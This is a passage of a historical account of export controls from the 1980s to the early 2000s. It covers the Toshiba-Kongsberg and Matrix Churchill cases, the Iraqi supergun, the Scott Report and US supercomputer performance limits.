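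In May 1986 it proposed rules with roughly the same definition. University research would normally count as fundamental, but it could lose that status if the university accepted specific national security controls on a government-sponsored project. *Controls on Sensitive Research* (1986) reports that university groups thought this condition contradicted the directive. A lawyer for Hewlett-Packard objected that the clause on industrial research mentioned "national security considerations" without explaining them. Agencies also disagreed about what "fundamental research" meant. One security official at the Energy Department thought that at least ten definitions were circulating there.

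The exclusion depends on whether people ordinarily publish such work, and only indirectly on how dangerous it is. A company therefore cannot use it for a manufacturing process it keeps secret, even though a university group that publishes similar work often can. A related exclusion for published technology later became important for published AI model weights. *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* (Rice, 2001) confirmed that the directive remained in effect, and the Defense Department has since reaffirmed it in at least two memoranda.

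### The Allen panel and the cost of controls

The Corson panel had left aside the much larger question of controls on industry. The National Academies assigned that question to a new panel under General Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff. Its members included Melvin Laird, a former Secretary of Defense, and Inman, who had presented the CIA's findings to the Senate, so the panel would be hard to dismiss as ignorant of the Soviet threat.

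*Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a National Academies report, drew on 18 months of work by a panel that visited Western Europe and Asia. The panel's consultants got unprecedented access to the Commerce Department's confidential license files, including a random sample of cases, so they could check some of what companies said about the export control system against government records.

The panel supported export controls that the allies applied together, and it thought the tightening since the late 1970s had been necessary. It objected to controls that the United States applied alone. If Japan or West Germany licensed a comparable product more easily, a customer could buy it there, and the Soviet Union might get the product anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that the panel wanted to align American controls with the allies' and end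 what it called the Defense Department's "de facto veto" over technology sales. The panel did not recommend a greater flow of technology to the East in general, although Allen thought more low-technology trade would do no serious harm.

Most public attention went to the panel's estimate that controls had cost the United States $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Lost exports to other Western countries accounted for $5.9 billion of that sum, and lost exports to the Soviet bloc for $1.4 billion. The other $2 billion covered license denials, lost profits, reduced research spending and administrative costs, although the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* described the whole sum as lost sales.

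The consultant William Finan prepared the estimate, drawing heavily on his firm's earlier study of how controls affected American companies. It therefore rests partly on the companies' own views of why they had lost business. A sales manager may sincerely blame licensing for the loss of an order that went to a cheaper or better competitor, and license files can't show whether the manager is right if the customer never placed an order with the company.

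Lost sales also overstate the cost to the economy, because people and factories that do not make one product can often make another. The Congressional Research Service (2000) explains that the real loss is the lost gains from trade, usually a fraction of the lost sales. It cites estimates of between $500 million and $14 billion a year for the static loss in the years before its report. The job figure is also too high if most of those workers would have found other work. But customers who leave may not come back, and a one-year estimate leaves out the sales lost in later years.

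Richard Perle, the assistant secretary whose office oversaw export controls at the Defense Department, denounced the report and its authors. The case for his policy was that controls saved far more than they cost. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet use of Western technology cost Western defense budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. If stricter controls could have prevented half of that, they would have been worthwhile even at a cost of $9.3 billion. But the West bore those costs despite existing controls, and nobody knew how much stricter ones would reduce them, particularly for goods the Soviets could buy elsewhere. The Toshiba case soon made the Defense Department's position easier to defend politically by turning illegal sales to the Soviet Union into a public scandal.

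### Proving foreign availability

American law offered companies a way to challenge a control on goods that foreign rivals already sold. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, as Congress amended it in 1985, a company could claim foreign availability either to get an item removed from the control list or to overturn the denial of a license. It had to show four things:

1. The foreign item came from outside the United States.
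2. The controlled country could actually obtain it.
3. It was of comparable quality.
4. The supply was large enough to make the American control ineffective.

Useful evidence included foreign catalogs and manuals, articles in trade publications, photographs, and sworn statements from people who had seen the product in use. Commerce was supposed to accept a company's written claims if reasonable evidence supported them, unless reliable evidence, such as a physical examination, expert opinion or secret intelligence, contradicted them. Commerce also had to consult the Defense Department and other agencies. If it found that the item was available abroad, the President could keep the control on national security grounds while he tried to persuade the foreign government to stop the supply. He had six months, or up to eighteen if the talks were making progress.

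Few claims succeeded, partly because foreign supply was hard to prove. A brochure could show that a Swiss grinder existed, but not that the Soviet Union could buy fifty of them with spare parts and service. The best evidence on quality and output belonged to the foreign manufacturer, which had little reason to help an American competitor back into the market. Officials at Defense could dispute whether two products were comparable, sometimes using intelligence that the company could not see. Companies also had less reason to make a claim because the one that did had to pay for collecting the evidence, while all its American competitors could export too if Commerce removed the item from the list.

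This procedure made companies' claims more useful to the government by requiring evidence that officials could check. However, a failed claim was weak evidence that buyers had no foreign source, since a company could easily be right but unable to prove it.

### Finding Common Ground

In the 1988 trade act, Congress asked the National Academies for another study of whether the system protected security without damaging American competitiveness. By the time *Finding Common Ground* (1991) appeared, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe and Germany had reunified, so it had to address what purpose export controls served when their main target was disappearing. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of that year.

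The National Academies panel proposed moving away from a general policy of denial toward the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. It wanted CoCom to remove controls on dual-use items step by step, as these countries showed that they would use the remaining sensitive goods for civilian purposes and allowed others to verify it. The panel also wanted the United States and its allies to put more effort into stopping the spread of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

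The new approach made the declared end use much more important. Officials enforcing an embargo could refuse a machine tool because the buyer was Soviet, but under the proposed system they would have to know what a particular factory was making and be able to check again after delivery. The Bucy task force had distrusted such safeguards. Inspectors might now get into factories that had been closed to them, but proliferation controls would have to cover many more countries, including some that the United States regarded as friendly.

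## 1981 to 2002: what companies said about machine tools for the Soviet Union and Iraq

Licensing officials already had reason to distrust declared end uses. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway lied to their governments to export advanced equipment to a Soviet shipyard. Two British forging companies asked their government about some unusual steel tubes, and officials told them they needed no license. The tubes turned out to be parts of an Iraqi gun. Managers at a third British company, Matrix Churchill, described machines for Iraqi arms factories as civilian goods, while one of them was also informing British intelligence.

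### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

The blade of a ship's propeller is a twisted surface, so a machine that cuts one has to move and tilt its cutter in several directions at once. Engineers call each independent movement an axis. In the early 1980s, CoCom allowed its members to sell communist countries equipment that controlled two axes at once. It required special permission for equipment that controlled three and banned the sale of anything that controlled more, according to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies.

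Around 1980, a Soviet trade organization asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, to find a supplier of nine-axis milling machines. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell four for about $17 million. Each was two stories high and could cut a propeller 11 meters across. The Soviet buyers wanted the computerized controllers to come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer, which signed its contract in April 1981.

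Both companies had strong reasons to want the business. Toshiba Machine had refused a similar Soviet order in the mid-1970s, and a French rival, Ratier-Forest, had apparently filled it. This time Toshiba Machine's president told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business", according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, which summarizes an inquiry that Toshiba commissioned from a New York law firm. Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy.

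Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis machine to improve an electric power utility in Leningrad. It invented a model number that did not appear in its sales brochures. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, reports that no MITI inspector questioned the application. When Soviet engineers came to see the machines, Toshiba's staff demonstrated the simple functions during working hours and the rest after the plant had emptied. In 1983 the company sold the Soviet Union four more machines, each with five axes, which it described as drilling equipment.

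Kongsberg told the Norwegian Trade Ministry that its controllers handled two axes. The ministry was used to relying on what the company told it. In 1977 Kongsberg had given it a product list that described this type of controller as outside the embargo, and in later applications the company cited the list without stating how many axes each unit controlled. The ministry was approving exports without knowing the number of axes, which determined whether CoCom allowed them. When Norwegian police examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974, they found that 112 had been exported in breach of the rules. Wicken thinks that only 17 of the 141 gave Soviet industry anything beyond what CoCom members would normally have accepted, because many of the others were three-axis units that the ministry could have approved.

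Customs officers in Norway and Japan were not equipped to examine such machines, so they relied on the companies' paperwork. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the companies downgraded the machines before shipping them and that Kongsberg employees restored them to full capability in Leningrad. If so, even an expert inspecting the machines at the dock might have found nothing wrong.

### The letter to CoCom

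Kazuo Kumagai, who had run Wako Koeki's Moscow office, lost his job and reportedly threatened to reveal the sale unless someone paid him. Nobody did, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had instead pieced the story together from clues. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) suggests the sale may have been discovered in more than one way.

The United States needed more than a year to get Japan and Norway to act. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by an unnamed CIA officer, reports that the United States first presented its intelligence to Japan in 1986, and Japan denied the allegations. In December a senior Pentagon official returned with more complete evidence, but Japan rejected it again, using information that Toshiba had supplied. After the United States raised the matter at a CoCom meeting in January 1987, the Norwegian Trade Ministry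 looked through Kongsberg's applications and found no sign of a violation. Both governments were checking whether the companies had falsified paperwork by relying on information from those same companies. A senior US Defense Department official had also trusted Kongsberg at first, telling the CIA that he knew the company and that it was clean.

Toshiba Machine's managers kept to their false account while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. The deception failed only after the press reported the allegations in the spring of 1987 and MITI called in the police. Norwegian police confirmed Kongsberg's involvement around the same time.

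The criminal penalties were light. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. Breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime under Norwegian law, so prosecutors at first charged only Kongsberg's sales manager, Bernard Green, with giving the ministry false information.

The commercial penalties were much heavier. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at a cost that King's College London puts at more than $100 million. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years. According to Marks, it also barred both companies and all of Toshiba Corporation from US government business for the same period.

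Toshiba's inquiry had found that nobody at the parent company knew of the sales. But in August 1987 the CIA told American officials that it had strong, though not conclusive, evidence that Toshiba Corporation had itself passed microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan denied this too. The Reagan administration, which opposed sanctions, unsuccessfully pressed the agency to revise its assessment.

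### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

The US Navy tracks submarines largely by sound, so quieter propellers make them harder to track. According to a Pentagon source quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, a secret American assessment found that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that counteracting these gains would cost $25 billion to $30 billion. Other estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a good way to measure it.

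The timing casts serious doubt on the Pentagon's view. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980, before Toshiba shipped anything. Kumagai, who had interpreted for Toshiba's technicians, said the machines were not fully tested until the fall of 1984. By then the Soviet Union had already launched the first of its quiet new Akula submarines. Norman Polmar, an American naval analyst, thought it highly unlikely that the machines had affected the latest classes. The technicians installed two of the machines in a shipyard that built only surface vessels, though Kumagai believed Soviet engineers were setting up the other two at night in a nearby submarine yard.

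Toshiba argued that French machines had reached the Soviet Union before its own. An American official replied, in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, that the submarines began to go silent only after the Japanese machines arrived. That claim is hard to reconcile with the dates above. Wicken's findings also support Toshiba's argument. Between 1974 and 1976, Kongsberg supplied controllers for French five-axis machines that went to Soviet customers, including the same Leningrad shipyard. CoCom's members disagreed at the time about whether the embargo covered these exports.

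Engines, pumps and water flowing past the hull also make noise, and Soviet engineers had reduced the noise from all of them. American shipyards still finished much of their propeller work by hand, and experts in Norway and the United States thought that Soviet workers could also make quiet propellers that way, though slowly. The machines probably helped mainly by letting the Soviet Union make good propellers faster for its fleet of about 300 submarines. That would be a real military gain, but a much smaller one than the Pentagon described.

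Some of those who made the larger claims had other reasons to make them. The CIA officer recalled that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for more spending on submarines. Wicken adds that the Pentagon's export control office was fighting a proposal in Congress to loosen controls, and that the scandal came at a very convenient time.

### The Iraqi supergun

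In 1988 SRC, a company based in Belgium, asked a British forge to make two steel tubes, 6 and 12 meters long and 605 millimeters wide. SRC would not say who the customer was or what the tubes were for. The forge was suspicious and reported the approach to the government. Sir Richard Scott, a senior judge, later investigated British exports to Iraq. The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* (1996) prints extracts from his report that show what officials did with this and similar warnings.

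The best-documented warning involved Walter Somers, a forging company in the English Midlands. In June 1988 Rex Bayliss of the company and Sir Hal Miller, a Conservative member of Parliament, raised concerns about tubes with the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), which licensed exports, and the Ministry of Defence. According to a note in the files of the Security Service, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, a Defence Ministry scientist considered three possible uses for such tubes: pressure vessels, nuclear equipment (which he thought unlikely) and gun barrels.

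The DTI decided that neither Walter Somers nor Sheffield Forgemasters, which had a similar order, needed an export license. Nobody at the department wrote down what Miller and Bayliss had said or what advice it gave Walter Somers, so the licensing staff could not see that the two companies' orders were connected. Britain had an interdepartmental group for sharing such information, the Restricted Enforcement Unit, but the officials who had heard the warnings did not use it.

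An official of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) insisted to Scott that by June 1988 the service had information that the Walter Somers tubes were "probably intended for use as gun-barrels". If that is true, Scott wrote, not passing it on was a serious omission. MI6 certainly knew by September 1989 that Iraq was working on a long-range gun. In December it put a one-line item about the gun in a digest that went to the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The item did not mention British companies, so a reader would have found it very hard to connect the gun with a license inquiry from a forge.

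David James, chairman of Walter Somers' former parent company, apparently supplied some of the missing evidence. He told Scott's inquiry that he had arranged for MI6 to photograph up to 1,000 documents from a factory overnight and return them unnoticed. According to The Independent, he said this ended a year-long search across Europe for the gun.

Customs officers seized the tubes at Teesport in April 1990. Nicholas Ridley, the trade secretary, told Parliament that two companies had approached his department in 1988, but that it had learned only a few days earlier that the goods were for a gun. He said that the government had "recently" become aware of the Iraqi project, although an earlier draft of his statement had said "last year". He also left out Miller's warning. According to The Herald, a government lawyer's confidential note for Customs did mention approaches to both departments.

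Scott concluded that the failure "went further than mere muddle", although he found no evidence that officials in 1988 had suspected anything as strange as the gun Iraq was building. SRC had hidden the end use from the companies, so they could not state it, but they reported what they knew, including the dimensions of the tubes and the customer's secrecy. Much of the later debate concerned ordinary-looking goods like these, which governments brought under catch-all rules after discovering how Iraq had armed itself.

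### Matrix Churchill

In 1987, an Iraqi-controlled company bought Matrix Churchill, a long-established machine-tool manufacturer in the English Midlands. Two of Matrix Churchill's contracts later became the subject of a criminal trial, which HM Customs & Excise's *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996) describes from the prosecutors' side. Under one contract, which came through a Chilean company, Matrix Churchill supplied Iraq with machines for making shell fuses. Under the other, code-named ABA, it supplied machines for making rocket-launcher parts. The company stated that the machines in both contracts were for civilian use, and the DTI granted the licenses.

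Britain was officially neutral in the Iran-Iraq War, and its export guidelines barred defense equipment that would "significantly enhance" either side's ability to prolong the conflict. An application that mentioned shell fuses might well have failed. In January 1988 Alan Clark, the trade minister, met representatives of the machine-tool industry to discuss these exports. A DTI official who attended later said that any guidance given there had assumed companies were supplying machines in good faith for civilian production, but the industry may have understood Clark quite differently.

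In December 1988, before a meeting with Clark and the Foreign Office minister William Waldegrave, officials told Lord Trefgarne, a defense minister, that intelligence sources indicated Matrix Churchill lathes worth £16.5 million were for making shells and missiles. According to extracts from Scott's report in The Independent's *The secret shift in arms sales policy concealed by ministers*, the three ministers had agreed by May 1989 to adopt a more liberal policy toward Iraq without announcing it. Waldegrave nevertheless signed letters telling members of Parliament that strict guidelines still applied.

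Paul Henderson, Matrix Churchill's managing director, was meanwhile a source for British intelligence. He handed over a bundle of blueprints in October 1989 and information on the ABA project in March 1990. Customs says he never revealed that his own company was supplying equipment for these military contracts. This may be true, but Customs was defending its decision to prosecute him. An intelligence report of October 13, 1989, did cover the exports in question. Customs investigators saw the report that year but missed its significance, and it was destroyed as a matter of routine the following May.

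These facts fit several explanations for the licenses. A US congressman said in a 1993 speech, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, that Britain had supposedly approved them because its intelligence services were using Matrix Churchill employees to learn about Iraq's purchasing network. He added that senior politicians had argued that the machine-tool industry needed the business. Both motives could easily have played a part, since refusing the licenses would have meant lost orders for the company and less access for the intelligence services.

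### The trial and the Scott Report

Customs began its inquiries in 1990 after West German authorities reported that Iraq was using Matrix Churchill machines for military purposes. In February 1991 it charged Henderson and two colleagues. According to Harwood's *Emergency Reform* (1997), Customs argued that they had deceived the government about the intended use of the machines. What the government had known and what Clark had told the industry were therefore crucial to the defense.

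Ministers signed public interest immunity certificates, which ask a court to keep official documents secret. The judge read the documents and ordered the release of the policy documents and edited versions of the intelligence papers. Clark had signed a statement that his remarks in 1988 concerned machines for general engineering. Under cross-examination in November 1992, he in effect accepted that exporters might have inferred that they need not state the machines' true use on their applications. The prosecution dropped its case, and the judge directed the jury to acquit all three men. The government set up Scott's inquiry almost immediately. In 2001 it compensated two of the men, according to SourceWatch's *Arms-to-Iraq affair*.

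In his report, published in February 1996, Scott thought there was strong evidence of "apparently deliberately deceptive statements" by Matrix Churchill executives to DTI officials and to Trefgarne, contrary to the popular story that the company had been entirely honest. He also thought this evidence had made the prosecutors so sure of the deception that they never seriously considered that the government might already have known the truth. In his view, they would not have brought the case if they had found and considered the intelligence report of October 1989. They also failed to interview any of the Foreign Office or Defence Ministry people involved in the licensing decisions.

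He was equally critical of the ministers, finding that they had deliberately failed to tell Parliament about the new policy, mainly because they feared public opposition. However, he accepted that Waldegrave and others who called it a flexible reading of the old guidelines had not meant to be duplicitous. He also rejected the charge that ministers had signed the certificates to send innocent men to prison, but he criticized the legal advice behind the certificates. The government's summary, also titled *The Scott Report*, emphasizes the findings in the government's favor. Its claim that there was no basis for accusing ministers of deliberately misleading Parliament is a generous reading, since Scott found that they had deliberately withheld the policy.

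### Who had the information

In all three cases, the license file did not reliably show what people elsewhere knew. The supergun is the clearest example, because two departments heard a warning in time to act on it, but the licensing staff never received a usable version.

In the Toshiba case, only the companies seem to have had the crucial information before the first machines left Japan. When American intelligence discovered the sale, the licensing authorities at first accepted the exporters' denials. MITI alone was responsible for Japanese export licenses, and no other department reviewed its decisions. Earlier, when a Japanese shipbuilder sold the Soviet Union a huge floating dock, MITI let the license stand even though Japan's Defense Agency had pointed out the dock's possible military use.

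Matrix Churchill is harder to explain as a failure to share information. Ministers responsible for export policy had heard that the lathes were for weapons, and they still wanted the trade to continue. The people who lacked this information, or failed to use it, were mostly in Parliament and Customs. Telling the licensing staff more might have changed very little, because the ministers had already decided what kind of answer they wanted. The false end-use statements were still useful to the ministers, because a file that described civilian machines was much easier to defend in public.

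### The Export Control Act 2002

Britain was still controlling exports under an emergency law from 1939. The law gave ministers very broad powers without specifying what the powers were for, and Parliament had little chance to examine the results. Scott criticized governments of both parties for relying on the law for so long, and recommended a comprehensive review of export licensing.

The Export Control Act 2002 replaced the wartime law. It lists the purposes for which ministers can impose controls, such as preventing harm to national security, the spread of weapons of mass destruction or abuses of human rights. Ministers must publish guidance on how they make licensing decisions and report to Parliament every year on how they have used their powers. The Act also allows controls on technology sent electronically, technical assistance, and sales that a British broker arranges between two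 foreign countries. Ministers may not restrict ordinary scientific communication or publication unless the restriction is necessary. This protection has a similar aim to the American exclusion for fundamental research.

These changes mainly address the secrecy of the Matrix Churchill affair. A government that quietly relaxed its policy would now have to publish figures that might reveal the change, though only after it had granted the licenses. The Act does much less about the failures in the supergun case. The government said in 1996 that it had already substantially improved how departments shared intelligence on exports, but those improvements were administrative procedures that still depended on an official recognizing a warning and writing it down.

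## 1990 to 2006: performance limits on computers and government review of encryption

Lathes improve slowly, so an export limit set in micrometers can stay useful for years. Computers improved so fast in the 1990s that ordinary office machines soon exceeded any limit officials set for supercomputers. Between 1991 and 2002 the US government raised its main performance limit for computer exports almost a thousandfold, relying heavily on computer makers to tell it what would soon be on sale. Over the same period it largely stopped trying to block exports of strong encryption software, but it still required makers to describe their products and report many of their sales.

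### Composite theoretical performance

In the 1980s there were so few supercomputers that governments could control them by name. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan, the main producers, jointly controlled the ten or so fastest machines. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, Commerce settled the details informally with the few American makers. It published no terms, and the makers came to see its decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the names with a performance limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

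The rules called this measure composite theoretical performance. An engineer could calculate it from a machine's specifications without running a program. For each processor, the engineer multiplied the rate of operations by a factor for word length, the number of bits in each operation. The factor was 1/3 + (word length)/96, so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. In a large machine whose processors shared one memory, the fastest processor counted in full and each of the others at 75 percent. Eight identical processors of 4,000 MTOPS each would come to 4,000 × (1 + 7 × 0.75), or 25,000 MTOPS.

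A licensing officer could repeat this formula's calculation using the maker's data sheet, but the formula did not account for how long a processor waits for data from memory or how fast the connections inside the machine are. According to a 2000 GAO report, officials, company representatives and academics compared calculated with actual performance in December 1997 and found that the figures could differ by a factor of two.

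### The Stanford test for a limit

Goodman and his co-authors also proposed a way to decide where the limit should be. They argued that controls on powerful computers make sense only if three conditions hold:

- Some problem of great importance to national security needs such a computer.
- A country of concern has the scientific and military ability to work on that problem.
- The machines have features that make them possible to control.

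They used these conditions to derive a lower and an upper bound for the performance limit. The lower bound was the performance that countries of concern could already get, either because they built such machines themselves or because similar machines had spread too widely to track. To judge whether a model was still controllable, the study considered its power, size and price, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many the maker sold and through whom. The upper bound was the performance at which the next group of important military applications began. A limit between these bounds would cover those applications without covering machines that officials had no hope of tracking. If there was no gap between the bounds, the controls were no longer justified.

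The Stanford group had only about three months. They interviewed people who ran military calculations, used a Defense Department database of about 700 applications, and got information on products and trends from computer makers. They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of research and development applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another group, which included battlefield surveillance and detailed military weather forecasts, began at about 10,000. So the controls passed the test in 1995, but Goodman and colleagues suspected that most military applications would run on uncontrollable machines by 2000, if they did not already.

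In 1998 GAO criticized the study for claiming without evidence that machines were uncontrollable. The study assumed that some American computers would reach countries of concern and that preventing this would cost too much, but it did not estimate how many would get through or what prevention would cost. Much of its market information came from computer companies, which could sell more machines without licenses if the lower bound was high. GAO also found few foreign competitors. Russia had reportedly never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. Two of the three big Japanese makers reported no sales to countries of concern, and the third gave only regional figures, which GAO could not use.

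The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept. This was a reasonable argument, since an American machine resold by a dealer in Hong Kong could be as useful to a Chinese laboratory as a Japanese machine. But the argument meant the department needed to know how many American machines were being diverted, and it had no good figures.

The Stanford group did not assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, although this was part of its assignment. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not systematically collect the information needed for this. The Defense Department had not made its own assessment before the government relaxed the controls in January 1996. In June 1998 the Energy Department completed one for nuclear weapons. It concluded that powerful computers would help China's program most, especially if a treaty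 banned nuclear tests. Russia would gain less because it already had so much test data. A country building its first, simple bomb could manage with personal computers.

In a second Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer found that the controls were still viable but much weaker. There were many military applications, but it was increasingly hard to find one that strongly met all three conditions.

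### Four tiers of countries

The January 1996 rules sorted countries into four tiers according to the risk they posed:

- **Tier 1** had 28 countries, including Japan and most of Western Europe. American companies could sell them any computer without a license.
- **Tier 2** had 106 countries, including South Korea, South Africa and most of Latin America. Computers above 10,000 MTOPS needed a license.
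- **Tier 3** had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, but only 2,000 for buyers engaged in military work or weapons proliferation.
- **Tier 4** consisted of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, which could buy almost nothing.

The Stanford study supported the limit of 7,000. But officials could not explain to GAO why they had chosen 2,000 for military buyers when, according to the study, exports of machines twice that powerful could not be controlled.

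A company selling a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a buyer in Russia now had to decide whether the buyer was civilian. The Commerce Department published warning signs and offered to research doubtful customers, but a company that felt confident did not have to ask. The number of computer licenses the department approved fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. In the 21 months after the change, American companies sent 77 powerful computers to China without individual licenses.

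### American computers in Russian nuclear laboratories

In January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had bought American supercomputers. Silicon Graphics, a California company, had sold four computers in 1996 to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories. The company said it had understood the computers were for modeling pollution. The laboratory's official name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute of Technical Physics, does not mention weapons, but anyone who looked up the institute would have learned that it worked on them.

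Russia's other main weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, acquired IBM computers through a dealer in Moscow. GAO counted 17 machines, while *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives 16. It reports that the United States had refused several requests to export computers to Russia for nuclear purposes. The US government demanded the IBM machines back, but after two years of talks it accepted their being moved to a new commercial computing center in the same closed city. It also discovered a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military institute in Changsha and got it back in November 1997.

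In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Silicon Graphics refused to meet GAO's auditors while it was under criminal investigation. In 2003 it pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and a $182,000 civil penalty.

Industry and government officials told GAO that companies often lacked the information to tell civilian from military customers in China. The Russian laboratories, however, were among the best-known nuclear weapons sites in the world. Almost any official who saw their names on an application would have stopped the sales, but the 1996 rules had removed the step at which an official would have seen them.

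### Notices before export and visits afterward

Congress restored part of that step in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. The act required a company to notify Commerce before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country. Commerce passed the notice to Defense, State, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If no agency objected in writing within ten days, the company could ship. Otherwise it needed a license.

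In 1999 GAO reported that Commerce had received 938 notices in the first thirteen months. The agencies cleared 828 and required a license for 101, and Commerce returned the other 9 as incomplete. Of the 101 license applications, Commerce approved 16, denied 6, and returned 79 without action. Those 79 exports were blocked unless the company applied again, and Commerce received very few new applications. In some cases the company sold the customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

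The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency raised 59 objections and Defense 55, while Commerce, which also promotes exports, raised 3. Agencies often didn't object if another agency already had, so these figures are only a rough measure of how strict each one was. Still, most of the objections came from officials who would not have seen these sales under the 1996 rules. Many concerned Chinese telecommunications companies, which the arms control agency believed had close ties to the military.

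GAO thought the best evidence that the system worked was that agencies had objected to nine sales to customers who had earlier received computers without a license. Four of the nine sales were to Indian customers, and agencies objected to those because of sanctions that followed India's nuclear tests in May 1998, so at most five show officials recognizing a danger that a seller had missed. But the notices required little of the government, and the ten-day wait was a small burden on most sellers. A company had to supply little more than the buyer's name and the planned use, and officials could compare these with intelligence that the company could not see.

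The act also required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after its delivery to a tier 3 country. Inspectors had to record the serial number, look for upgrades, ask who had remote access to the machine and watch for signs of military activity. In the first year they completed visits for 104 of 390 computers. China had received 191 of the machines, and inspectors verified only one of them. China had allowed no such visits before June 1998. After that it allowed them only for exports with a Chinese end-user certificate, which Commerce did not require until 1999.

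All 104 completed visits had favorable results. One unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user, so the visits could detect machines that had moved. But Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that a user could easily hide what a computer was doing, and the inspectors had no special training in computers. A proper check would have required an expert to study the machine's internal records. Commerce could demand computer logs under some licenses but told GAO it no longer reviewed them.

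The government also relied on the makers' sales records, which had gaps. One company gave Commerce end-use statements from its dealers and listed the purpose of several computers as "resale". Another required its dealers by contract to get a statement from the final customer. By January 2002, Commerce had a backlog of about 700 visits, some to computers that no longer needed a license.

### Rising limits and clusters of ordinary machines

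The limits for tier 3 kept rising after 1996. The first two figures in the table predate the tiers and applied more generally.

| Year announced | Limit in MTOPS | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Replaced the list of named supercomputers |
| 1993 | 1,500 | Makers' workstations were passing 195; the US wanted 2,000, but Japan did not agree |
| 1995 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military | Stanford estimate of what was becoming uncontrollable |
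| 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military | Faster ordinary processors |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Faster ordinary processors |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Makers expected to sell eight-processor machines of 26,000 by early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Growing availability of computing power, including through clusters |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Makers expected to sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors |

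Faster chips made the limits on computer performance outdated. By 1998 a personal computer with a new Intel chip was rated at about 408 MTOPS, twice the supercomputer limit of 1991. New desktop computers in 2004 were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the faster ones would have needed a license for export to Russia under the 1996 rules.

The computer industry strongly influenced the new limits. For the August 2000 increase, the government used industry forecasts of what would be on sale within six months. A forecast is harder to check than a data sheet, and a computer maker loses nothing if its forecast is too optimistic. GAO later found that the January 2002 increase relied too heavily on evidence from trade associations and big manufacturers, IT World Canada reported. Machines with 32 processors had not become widely available as expected. Only one of ten companies that GAO surveyed had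 a 32-processor machine with Itanium chips, and Hewlett-Packard, the chip's biggest backer, had released nothing with more than 16 processors.

The 1998 act required the President to justify each increase by describing every significant military use of computers up to the new limit and its effect on national security. The August 2000 report covered 22 uses, although the second Stanford study had listed 172. The report also cited that study to argue that most countries in tiers 2 and 3 could do little military work with such computers, but Goodman, Wolcott and Homer had written that they could not answer this question because the government had given them so little information. GAO also found the justifications for the 1999 and January 2001 increases inadequate.

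Meanwhile, users had found that they could get around the limits by linking many ordinary computers with a fast network and dividing a problem among them. Such a cluster could have the power of a supercomputer. The first Stanford study had "only minimally considered" clusters, although it recommended more work on them. In May 1999 an industry advisory committee told Commerce that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed this in February 2000. Six months later the government set the limit for a single machine at 28,000 MTOPS.

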